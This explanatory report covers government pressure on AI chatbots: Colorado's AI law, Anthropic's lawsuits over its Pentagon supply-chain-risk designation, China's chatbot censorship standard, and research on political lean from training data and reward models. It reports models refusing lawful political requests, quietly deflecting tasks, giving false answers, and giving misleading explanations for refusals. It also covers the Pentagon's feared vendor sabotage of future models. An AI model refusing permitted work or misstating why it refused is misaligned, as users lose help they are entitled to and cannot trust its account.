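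On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It requires transparency and documentation, and gives people certain rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) said that xAI's lawsuit was still pending that month and could delay the new law. The definition that xAI's original complaint attacked most was tied to the duty Colorado dropped, so the complaint applies poorly to the new law. A federal proposal against state AI laws in July still cited the repealed law, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

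### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While the Justice Department was accusing Colorado of coercing AI companies, it was also defending the Pentagon against a similar accusation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

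On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to their military work.

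Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, one of which defines such a risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review a designation made under one of the two laws.

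| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Temporarily blocked the ban on federal use, the bar on contractors and the first designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the second designation during the case |
| 27 August | District court in California | Gave Anthropic final judgment on most claims and cancelled the first designation |
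| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the second designation, 2–1 |

To win a retaliation claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

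Rita Lin, the judge in California, found that Anthropic had proved all three points. The protected speech was the company's public argument about military AI. She relied heavily on officials' own words as evidence of motive. A Pentagon memo said that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. Lin didn't believe this, because the two restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

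The case for the Pentagon is that a military can't depend on a supplier that may object to how it fights. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. The America First Policy Institute, where he works, supports Trump's agenda, but a Democratic defence secretary wouldn't want to need a supplier's approval before an operation either.

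The appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon. In an April order, the court had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised security work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. He found no constitutional violation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

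The two courts differ most over how much evidence the government needs to justify a fear of sabotage. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, so the remaining worry was that the company might hide something in a future version. Lin wanted a concrete reason to expect that and found none, while Katsas accepted the Pentagon's prediction as reasonable. His view is easier to defend for weapons systems, where even a small risk could be disastrous, than for the wider measures that Lin reviewed, under which a defence contractor couldn't use Claude even for its payroll.

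After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold while both sides waited for the Washington ruling.

Neither case concerned Claude's political answers, and Lin explicitly did not decide whether the government had also discriminated by content or viewpoint. But the Pentagon warned in its memo that Claude could contain "hidden biases". If a reasonable fear of how a vendor might design its system in the future is enough, a later administration could try the same argument against a company whose politics it distrusts, at least for national security systems.

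### Where the buyer's freedom ends

The government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator because it has to choose products and get work done. An agency that orders a brief, nonpartisan chatbot for its benefits office is only specifying what it wants, whereas requiring the same of every chatbot would be dictating speech to the public. When a contractor claims that an agency punished it for speaking, courts therefore use a more flexible test, weighing the contractor's interest in speaking on public matters against the government's interest in running its operations well. They developed the test for public employees in a 1968 case about a teacher named Pickering. In 1996 they extended it to contractors in the case of Umbehr, a Kansas rubbish collector who had criticised his county's commissioners.

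Lin held that this test didn't apply to Anthropic because the government had done more than choose a supplier. It had barred the company from all federal work and told private contractors not to do business with it, which she considered an exercise of the power to govern. She added that the government would have lost even under the buyer's test. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to pick another AI vendor, but said officials could not end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. When she asked the government's lawyer whether they could, the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

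The First Amendment also limits what the government can demand in a contract. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't use the money to control what the groups said outside the programme. By the same reasoning, an agency can probably require the version of Claude or Grok that it buys to avoid partisan answers, though vague terms and secret tests would still be open to challenge. It probably couldn't require the company to change its public chatbot as a condition of the purchase. But many companies build both products on the same underlying model, so a condition on the government's version may in practice change the public one. No court has decided whether the First Amendment allows that.

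## State censorship rules and their effect on chatbots at home and abroad

China's government publishes a list of content that chatbots must not produce, and companies have to test their models against it before the public can use them. In the American disputes, by contrast, it is hard to find out what officials wanted and whether a company obeyed. The Chinese test is officially called a safety test. The word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the test covers leaked personal data, racist answers and attacks on the socialist system.

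### China's safety test

China's basic rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the main provisions. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Article 17 requires companies to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launching a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, an analysis by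 CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia.

A national standard turns these broad bans into a test with pass marks. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since 1 November 2025 and grew out of a technical document from February 2024. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so missing a pass mark isn't automatically an offence. But according to its introduction, the standard supports the filing process, so any company that wants to launch a chatbot has a strong reason to meet it.

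*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image and "false and harmful information", but also terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest include copyright, privacy, defamation and unreliable medical answers. A Western developer would recognise most of these risks and could agree with much of the list.

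| What the company checks | Pass mark | Status in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | No more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content | Requirement |
| Answers to a sample of risky questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | Requirement |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused | Reference appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | At most 5% refused | Reference appendix |

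The company writes the questions itself. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 for testing answers, another of at least 500 that the model should refuse and a third of at least 500 that it shouldn't. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the first bank and at least 300 from each of the others. With exactly 300 from each, a model passes the refusal tests if it refuses at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The appendix also calls for a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords, updated weekly.

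Because of the limit on refusals, a company can't pass by making its model refuse every political question. The permitted questions must include some about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". The model has to discuss the political system without harming the national image, and the easiest way to do that is to train it to give the approved answer.

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and often update their models. But the regulator does check, and Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report on audits in which specialised teams concentrated on answers to politically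 sensitive questions. After a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that companies such as 360, a security firm, had become more accurate at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content".

China therefore meets the first two parts of the test for government control more clearly than any American case does. Officials demand changes to political content that only their own bans make unlawful, and they can keep a product off the market. Political criteria come first on China's list for reviewing models before release, while the American review has no known political criterion. The Chinese regulator's report on its campaign also suggests that outputs changed, but independent measurements are better evidence because a regulator has an interest in announcing success.

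### What Chinese models refuse and distort

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations with nearly every model. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time.

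Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in this part of the study. These figures are less reliable than the refusal rates because the automatic scoring agreed with human judges only 83% of the time, and because a model may invent a biography when it knows little about the person.

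Two comparisons help narrow down the cause. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so Chinese models weren't just worse at answering. Switching from Chinese to English made less difference than switching from a Chinese company's model to an American company's, so the language of the training text can't fully explain the gap. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was also the only one released before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also originated at a university, and one model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove causation.

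Most of those models date from 2023. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones with a stronger design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Kimi, for instance, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but referred the user to official channels when the request named Chinese cities.

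| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Refused when set in an invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0% |

Nothing else in the request changed, so a generally cautious model would have refused at about the same rate each time. The difference in the Chinese models' refusal rates was therefore due to China being the subject.

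The Chinese models' refusals also resemble human censors' deletions. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often left criticism of the government alone but deleted posts that could bring people together for collective action. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. The models refused 54% of requests to organise people *in support of* the government, which fits an aim of preventing crowds better than one of suppressing opposition.

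However, the models were less selective than the censors, because they also refused 42% of requests that merely criticised a government. When asked to classify the requests, three of the four Chinese models agreed, and 95% of the time they correctly labelled such criticism as harmless to public order, meaning that it didn't mobilise anyone. A company that may lose its licence to operate has little to gain from a model that makes this distinction. Liu and colleagues suggest such caution as one explanation, but can't rule out the training data or a side effect of other safety training.

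In Chinese, about 23% of the models' political answers avoided the task without saying so, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would therefore miss much of the restriction.

The evidence doesn't show that Chinese models refuse more of every kind of political request. Liu and colleagues also compared harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with equally harmful non-political ones. Chinese models seemed more cautious about the political requests, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and it disappeared when two permissive American models were left out.

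Another test, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), mainly measured which models would write social media posts that spread claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets. As a check, the researchers also asked for posts about claims that were critical of China but well supported by facts. All but one of the Chinese models complied with these requests 55 to 78 percentage points less often than with requests about harmless political claims. The exception, GLM 5.2 from Z.ai, shows that a Chinese company can release a model without this pattern. The check also exposed a weakness in safety scores of this kind, which can give a model the same credit for refusing to repeat well-supported criticism of China as for refusing to repeat a false claim.

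Outside politics, censorship is rare but sometimes blocks ordinary questions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) recorded 18 lasting refusals (0.08%) in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models to answer questions about company reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi, when used through its maker's own service, also refused six questions about Nintendo, apparently by mistake. An analyst who met one of these refusals would probably blame a technical fault. DeepSeek also refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao.

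How easily users outside China can avoid its restrictions depends on whether these are in filters around the model or in the model itself. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit that put 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese, found that the company's service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. A foreign company can avoid a filter like this by downloading the model and running it on its own computers. Restrictions the model learned in training are harder to avoid. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, cites research by Naseh and colleagues in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to smaller models that developers had trained on its answers. A business outside China could therefore inherit Chinese restrictions by using a free model.

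### Rules and orders elsewhere

Few other governments have anything like China's system, and some of the measures that critics group with it are much narrower.

In March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology briefly told platforms to get explicit government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users. It issued this advisory on 1 March, after Gemini told a user in February that some experts had described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist and a minister said publicly that the answer broke Indian law. The industry protested, and on 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. It dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels warning users of possible errors, but still told platforms not to let their models produce unlawful content, show bias or threaten the integrity of elections.

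The minister had objected to an opinion about his own prime minister, so there is a strong case that this was viewpoint discrimination. The dispute's effect on Gemini is less clear. Google announced on 12 March that it was restricting answers about elections in India, but it had announced a similar restriction in December 2023, before the dispute.

On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara ordered a block on particular X posts in which Grok had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. The chatbot itself stayed available in Turkey. Insulting the president is a crime there, punishable by up to four years in prison, and Turkish courts had long used such laws against human users. A law that gives a president special protection from insult restricts political speech, even when the insults are as vulgar as Grok's were. It's hard to say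 whether the order changed Grok, because xAI was rewriting the chatbot's instructions that same week over antisemitic answers.

The evidence on Russia comes from how its chatbots behave. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared how often models refused to answer questions about political figures in different languages, and found that two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, refused very often in Russian. Some of these refusals may be harmless, since the study sometimes counted a model as refusing when it said it didn't know the person.

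American critics use the word "censorship" most often about the European Union, whose rules are the hardest to classify. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with reports of illegal content, and the largest platforms and search engines must also assess and reduce risks to elections and "civic discourse". The act was written for services such as Facebook and X, so it clearly covers Grok's posts on X but fits a standalone chatbot less well. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks".

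Neither law lists forbidden opinions, sets a quota for refusals or requires companies to submit a chatbot's political answers for approval before launch. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and a refusal to give researchers data. Vance had described the expected fine as punishment for not engaging in censorship, but that description doesn't match the grounds for the fine.

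The critics' argument about vague wording is stronger. If a regulator can demand that a company reduce risks to civic discourse, the company may remove lawful posts or make its chatbot avoid a subject to avoid trouble with the regulator. Lukianoff made the same objection to Biden's order. The documents that Jordan's committee obtained from technology companies may show whether European officials have used the law this way against social media. Nobody has yet identified a political answer from a chatbot that changed because of the law.

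Europe's clearest speech bans come from national laws. In November 2025 French prosecutors began investigating Grok after it wrote, in French, that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France but legal in the United States, while a truthful answer would have been legal in both. An American company that offers one chatbot in both countries therefore has to vary its answers by location, apply the French rule everywhere or risk prosecution.

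### State-written text in training data

A government can also influence a chatbot it has no power over, because language models learn from text that governments helped write. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) tested this in six linked studies, five of them about China.

To identify state-written text, researchers used about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department, and another 199,000 from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular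 political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

Companies don't publish the training data of models such as ChatGPT and Claude, so the researchers tested whether commercial models could complete distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles when given the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, which would be very unlikely unless the text had been in their training data.

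The next study was an experiment, and it provides the best evidence of cause and effect. The researchers took Llama 2, a model from Meta that anyone can download, and trained copies of it further on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar subjects and dates
- ordinary Chinese web pages

All three made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. The original model described China as an autocratic country, but after training on the full set of scripted articles it described China as a democracy.

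The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages with similar writing, such as Japanese. If state text had shaped commercial models in the same way, their answers should also favour Beijing more in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell which language each came from, and had nine research assistants pick the one more favourable to China's government. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance.

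Newer and larger models did no better. With a language model as the judge, the answer to the question in Chinese was more favourable in 84% of cases for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions from real users. In one example from the research, reported by the Associated Press, ChatGPT was asked whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China isn't generally considered one, but in Chinese that "it depends on how you define 'democracy.'"

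The sixth study covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam and Poland, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. The less free a country's media, the more the models' answers tended to favour its government when the question was in the national language rather than English. This is only a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from freer ones in many other ways.

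Waight and colleagues concede that none of their six studies is conclusive on its own. The most obvious alternative explanation is that people who write in Chinese are fonder of China, with or without state control. The Llama experiment counts against this as a full explanation, because scripted news had a stronger effect than ordinary Chinese web pages. But Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text before, so a commercial model trained on a larger and more varied collection might change less. Together, the six studies make a good case that state media affects commercial chatbots, but they don't show how much of the difference between languages it accounts for.

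Here too, the government influences chatbots without controlling them. The Publicity Department wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, and many date from before anyone used a chatbot. The Associated Press reported that the researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots' output, although they expected governments to try. Some may have already started. Quelle and colleagues describe a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites, called Pravda, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some observers suspect that it was meant to get Russian claims into AI training data, because it published far more than human readers could use.

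Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School in Barcelona, told the Associated Press that developers could stop treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as independent sources. Developers already remove exact duplicates, so the difficulty would be detecting the same message after local editors have reworded it. Training text can also affect how a model treats domestic political parties, although no single ministry writes the text about them.

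### Refusals to criticise foreign rulers

Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which reported the refusals to write pamphlets about Thailand's king and China's leader, studied a different effect. It used only English and mainly measured what models refuse to write.

In March 2026 the board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It reached them through cloud services hosted mostly in the United States, from an internet address in Australia. There were seven kinds of request:

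- a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about a leader or institution
- a yes-or-no opinion on whether they had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against them, or whether to support them
- an argument that violence against them was justified, or a limerick endorsing violence

The requests covered five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The board repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 answers.

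For flyers and ordinary limericks, models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the free ones. The other requests showed no such gap, with models refusing to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups and refusing nearly all requests about violence. These figures are averages, and refusal rates differed widely between models, as the board's figures for eight of them show.

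| Model | Refused, free places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The board's separate table on Taiwan gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25%, although the text says it never refused. The numbers would match if the table had swapped the labels of the Google and DeepSeek models, and it seems to have swapped those of OpenAI's two models as well. The overall averages and the figures for Claude don't have this problem.

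An American model has the largest gap on these requests, so a company can produce this pattern without a Chinese regulator. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash scored zero, so the pattern is avoidable, at least under these test conditions. The board switched off the cloud services' extra filters and told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, so the public chatbots may behave differently.

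The models' explanations were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president, with the explanation that it couldn't target world leaders "regardless of country", but it made the flyer against Trump all five times. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, which doesn't apply in Australia or the United States. A user would reasonably take either explanation for company policy, but the board warns that a model's explanation doesn't show what caused its answer.

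The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, but named training data, the companies' safety training and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. Taiwan has free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5% for the other free places. A model that only copied each country's speech laws would treat Taiwan like Japan. China's claim to the island makes Taiwan a delicate subject, and models may have learned to avoid delicate subjects in general.

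Models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks. Flyers are meant for protests, and a protester in Bangkok or Riyadh could go to prison for carrying one. The requests didn't say where the user was, and models usually can't see a user's internet address, so they probably couldn't distinguish a student in Brisbane from one in Bangkok. Several refusals mentioned danger to people. When models did give an opinion, they were less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments, and they advised against protests there mostly because of the risk.

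The experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests the same thing. The American models refused 15% of requests to organise people but only 0.5% of requests that just expressed a political opinion, while the Chinese models often refused plain criticism. The American pattern looks more like concern for users' safety than deference to Beijing. These refusals can still help a dictator, since dissidents abroad also need flyers, and people inside the country may prefer to judge the risk for themselves.

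A researcher could easily test this explanation by repeating the board's requests with one added sentence, such as "I live in Brisbane and the protest is here." If the refusals disappeared, they were probably meant to protect the user. If they remained, the training text or a company's caution about foreign laws would be a more likely cause.

Outsiders can't test for private government requests. The board therefore wants AI companies to publish the government demands that affect a model's output, at every stage from training to release. It also wants them to tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has shaped an answer. Google, Meta and X already publish some figures on government requests to remove content.

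## How a political lean gets into a model

Waight and colleagues traced one kind of political lean to news that a government had scripted. Governments don't script most political text, and post-training and the system prompt can also produce a lean. To find out how much pre-training, post-training and the system prompt each contribute, researchers try to change one and keep the others fixed. This is cheap for a system prompt but very expensive for pre-training, so the evidence is weakest for what may be the most important stage.

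### The text in pre-training

Because the training data of the leading chatbots is secret, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training data is public. They used language models to label each document in large random samples of the English data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, only about 5% of the pre-training documents leaned left or right. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, with ratios ranging from 1.66 to 2.55.

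The true imbalance may be larger, because when the same method was tested on news articles that people had already labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. The left-leaning documents also contained more about minority rights and renewable energy, while the right-leaning documents contained more about markets, Christianity and gun laws.

Ceron and colleagues then asked the models to respond to 239 policy statements from European voting guides, in many wordings. They compared the answers with the text on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. On law and order, for example, most of the text and most of the models had no clear stance.

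This high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four pre-training collections took nearly the same positions, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon's text would probably predict Olmo's answers about as well as Olmo's own text does. Ceron and colleagues say they haven't shown cause and effect. Waight and colleagues still came closest to a controlled experiment when they gave Llama 2 extra training on Chinese news. Their experiment shows that text can change a finished model's answers, but not how different an American chatbot's lean would be if its developers had started with a different mix of left-wing and right-wing text.

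### Examples and raters

Post-training uses much less political text than pre-training, but that text is more one-sided. In the collection of model answers used to post-train Olmo, Ceron and colleagues counted 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Olmo's positions leaned the same way before and after this training but mostly became firmer, which suggests that post-training strengthened an existing lean. Of the three models, only Olmo had public data for every stage, so these findings may not hold for other models.

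*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) makes a similar before-and-after comparison with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Tam gave the pretrained and post-trained models the same 84 unfinished sentences. The pretrained model completed "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy a disaster, and wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained model described the policy neutrally and began to set out arguments on both sides of the abortion debate.

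Tam also examined the model's internal activity, where she had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text. Scores along this direction covered a range of about 1.75 before post-training and 0.40 after it. Post-training seems to have hidden the model's partisanship without erasing it, because the direction was still there and Tam had used it in earlier work to make the post-trained model write more partisan text. But she found the direction in the post-trained model, and she warns that scores for the model before post-training may not measure partisanship in the same way.

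The type of post-training matters too. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) trained models to argue for particular political parties in simulated coalition talks, starting with examples of each party's rhetoric. The paper reports that examples alone give a model the party's style, but it goes back to sounding like an encyclopedia under hostile questioning. The next step was to train the model on pairs of answers, one partisan and one neutral or opposed, to prefer the partisan one. This makes the neutral answer less likely, whereas an example only makes the partisan answer more likely. If this is right, a consistent bias in ratings could affect a chatbot more durably than a few one-sided examples.

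*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether liberal and conservative raters produce different models. The researchers had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to questions about gender, then trained separate copies of seven models on liberal ratings and on an equal number of conservative ratings. Conservatives rated the answers 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, but the models trained on liberal ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative ratings. Toxicity did not differ significantly.

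So the raters' politics affected the models, but not by much. Ali and colleagues didn't test the models for political lean, so their result doesn't show whether conservative raters would produce a more conservative chatbot. They also found that how ratings are combined can matter more than who the raters are. Replacing male raters with female ones reduced toxicity by 0.035 on their scale, while keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote reduced it by 0.084.

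### The reward model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for how a reward model's scores change a chatbot. Training multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving one answer rather than another by a factor that grows with the difference in their rewards.

Suppose a pretrained model produces a reply in favour of higher taxes on the wealthy 60% of the time and a reply against them 40% of the time. If the reward model is neutral and scores both replies equally, the existing lean remains and the split stays at 60 to 40. If it scores the first reply one point higher, and one point multiplies the odds by 2.7, the split becomes about 80 to 20. A lean can therefore come from the pretrained model, the reward model or both.

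In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets of material such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They removed the little political content they found and used each dataset to train three sizes of Pythia. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still favoured left-leaning statements.

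Fulay and colleagues checked whether writing style could explain this. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for instance, a reward model might confuse the two. A model that only counts short sequences of words would make the same mistake, but its results resembled those of the real reward models on only one of the four collections, and the researchers did not determine the cause.

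A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, and Christian and colleagues have since proposed that it may inherit that model's values. They trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with identical ratings and settings, then had each score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about freedom and achievement, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. Training on more ratings narrowed the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. But another team's reward models, trained with a different method, still had a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

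This fits the 2024 result, since Pythia's training text leaned left, but freedom and love aren't party positions. To test whether this holds for political lean, someone would have to repeat Fulay and colleagues' experiment with pretrained models that lean in different directions.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that how closely a reward model matched people's opinions depended mainly on the choice of model, but that different reward models consistently favoured the opinions of the same social groups. Training depends on which answer ranks higher, not on the absolute scores, so reward models that look quite different could still push chatbots in the same direction.

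### Instruction tuning and model size

According to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), the dominant explanation for the left lean is that models learn liberal Western values from the people who rate their answers. The idea goes back to a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that pretrained models moved left after post-training. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that other studies also found a stronger left lean after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

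In January 2026, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu reported nearly the opposite in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They swapped the names of politicians, countries and companies in otherwise identical sentences and measured how the judgements of 16 models changed. The models treated left-wing politicians better than right-wing ones both with and without instruction tuning. But the average size of the bias across all three kinds of name was smaller in the tuned models, at 0.346 compared with 0.432 in the untuned ones. The exact figures are doubtful because the paper gives the same two numbers for how much the bias varied between languages, and one pair is probably a copying error.

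These findings conflict less than they seem to. Questionnaires measure stated opinions, which pretrained models are bad at giving. Olmo's pretrained version already leaned left but answered inconsistently, and post-training made its positions clearer. In the name-swapping test, each sentence contains enough evidence for a correct answer, and instruction tuning probably trains the model to rely on that evidence. The same training could therefore make a model state its opinions more firmly and treat politicians more fairly. This doesn't explain why the pretrained models of 2023 leaned right, but those were older and had different training data.

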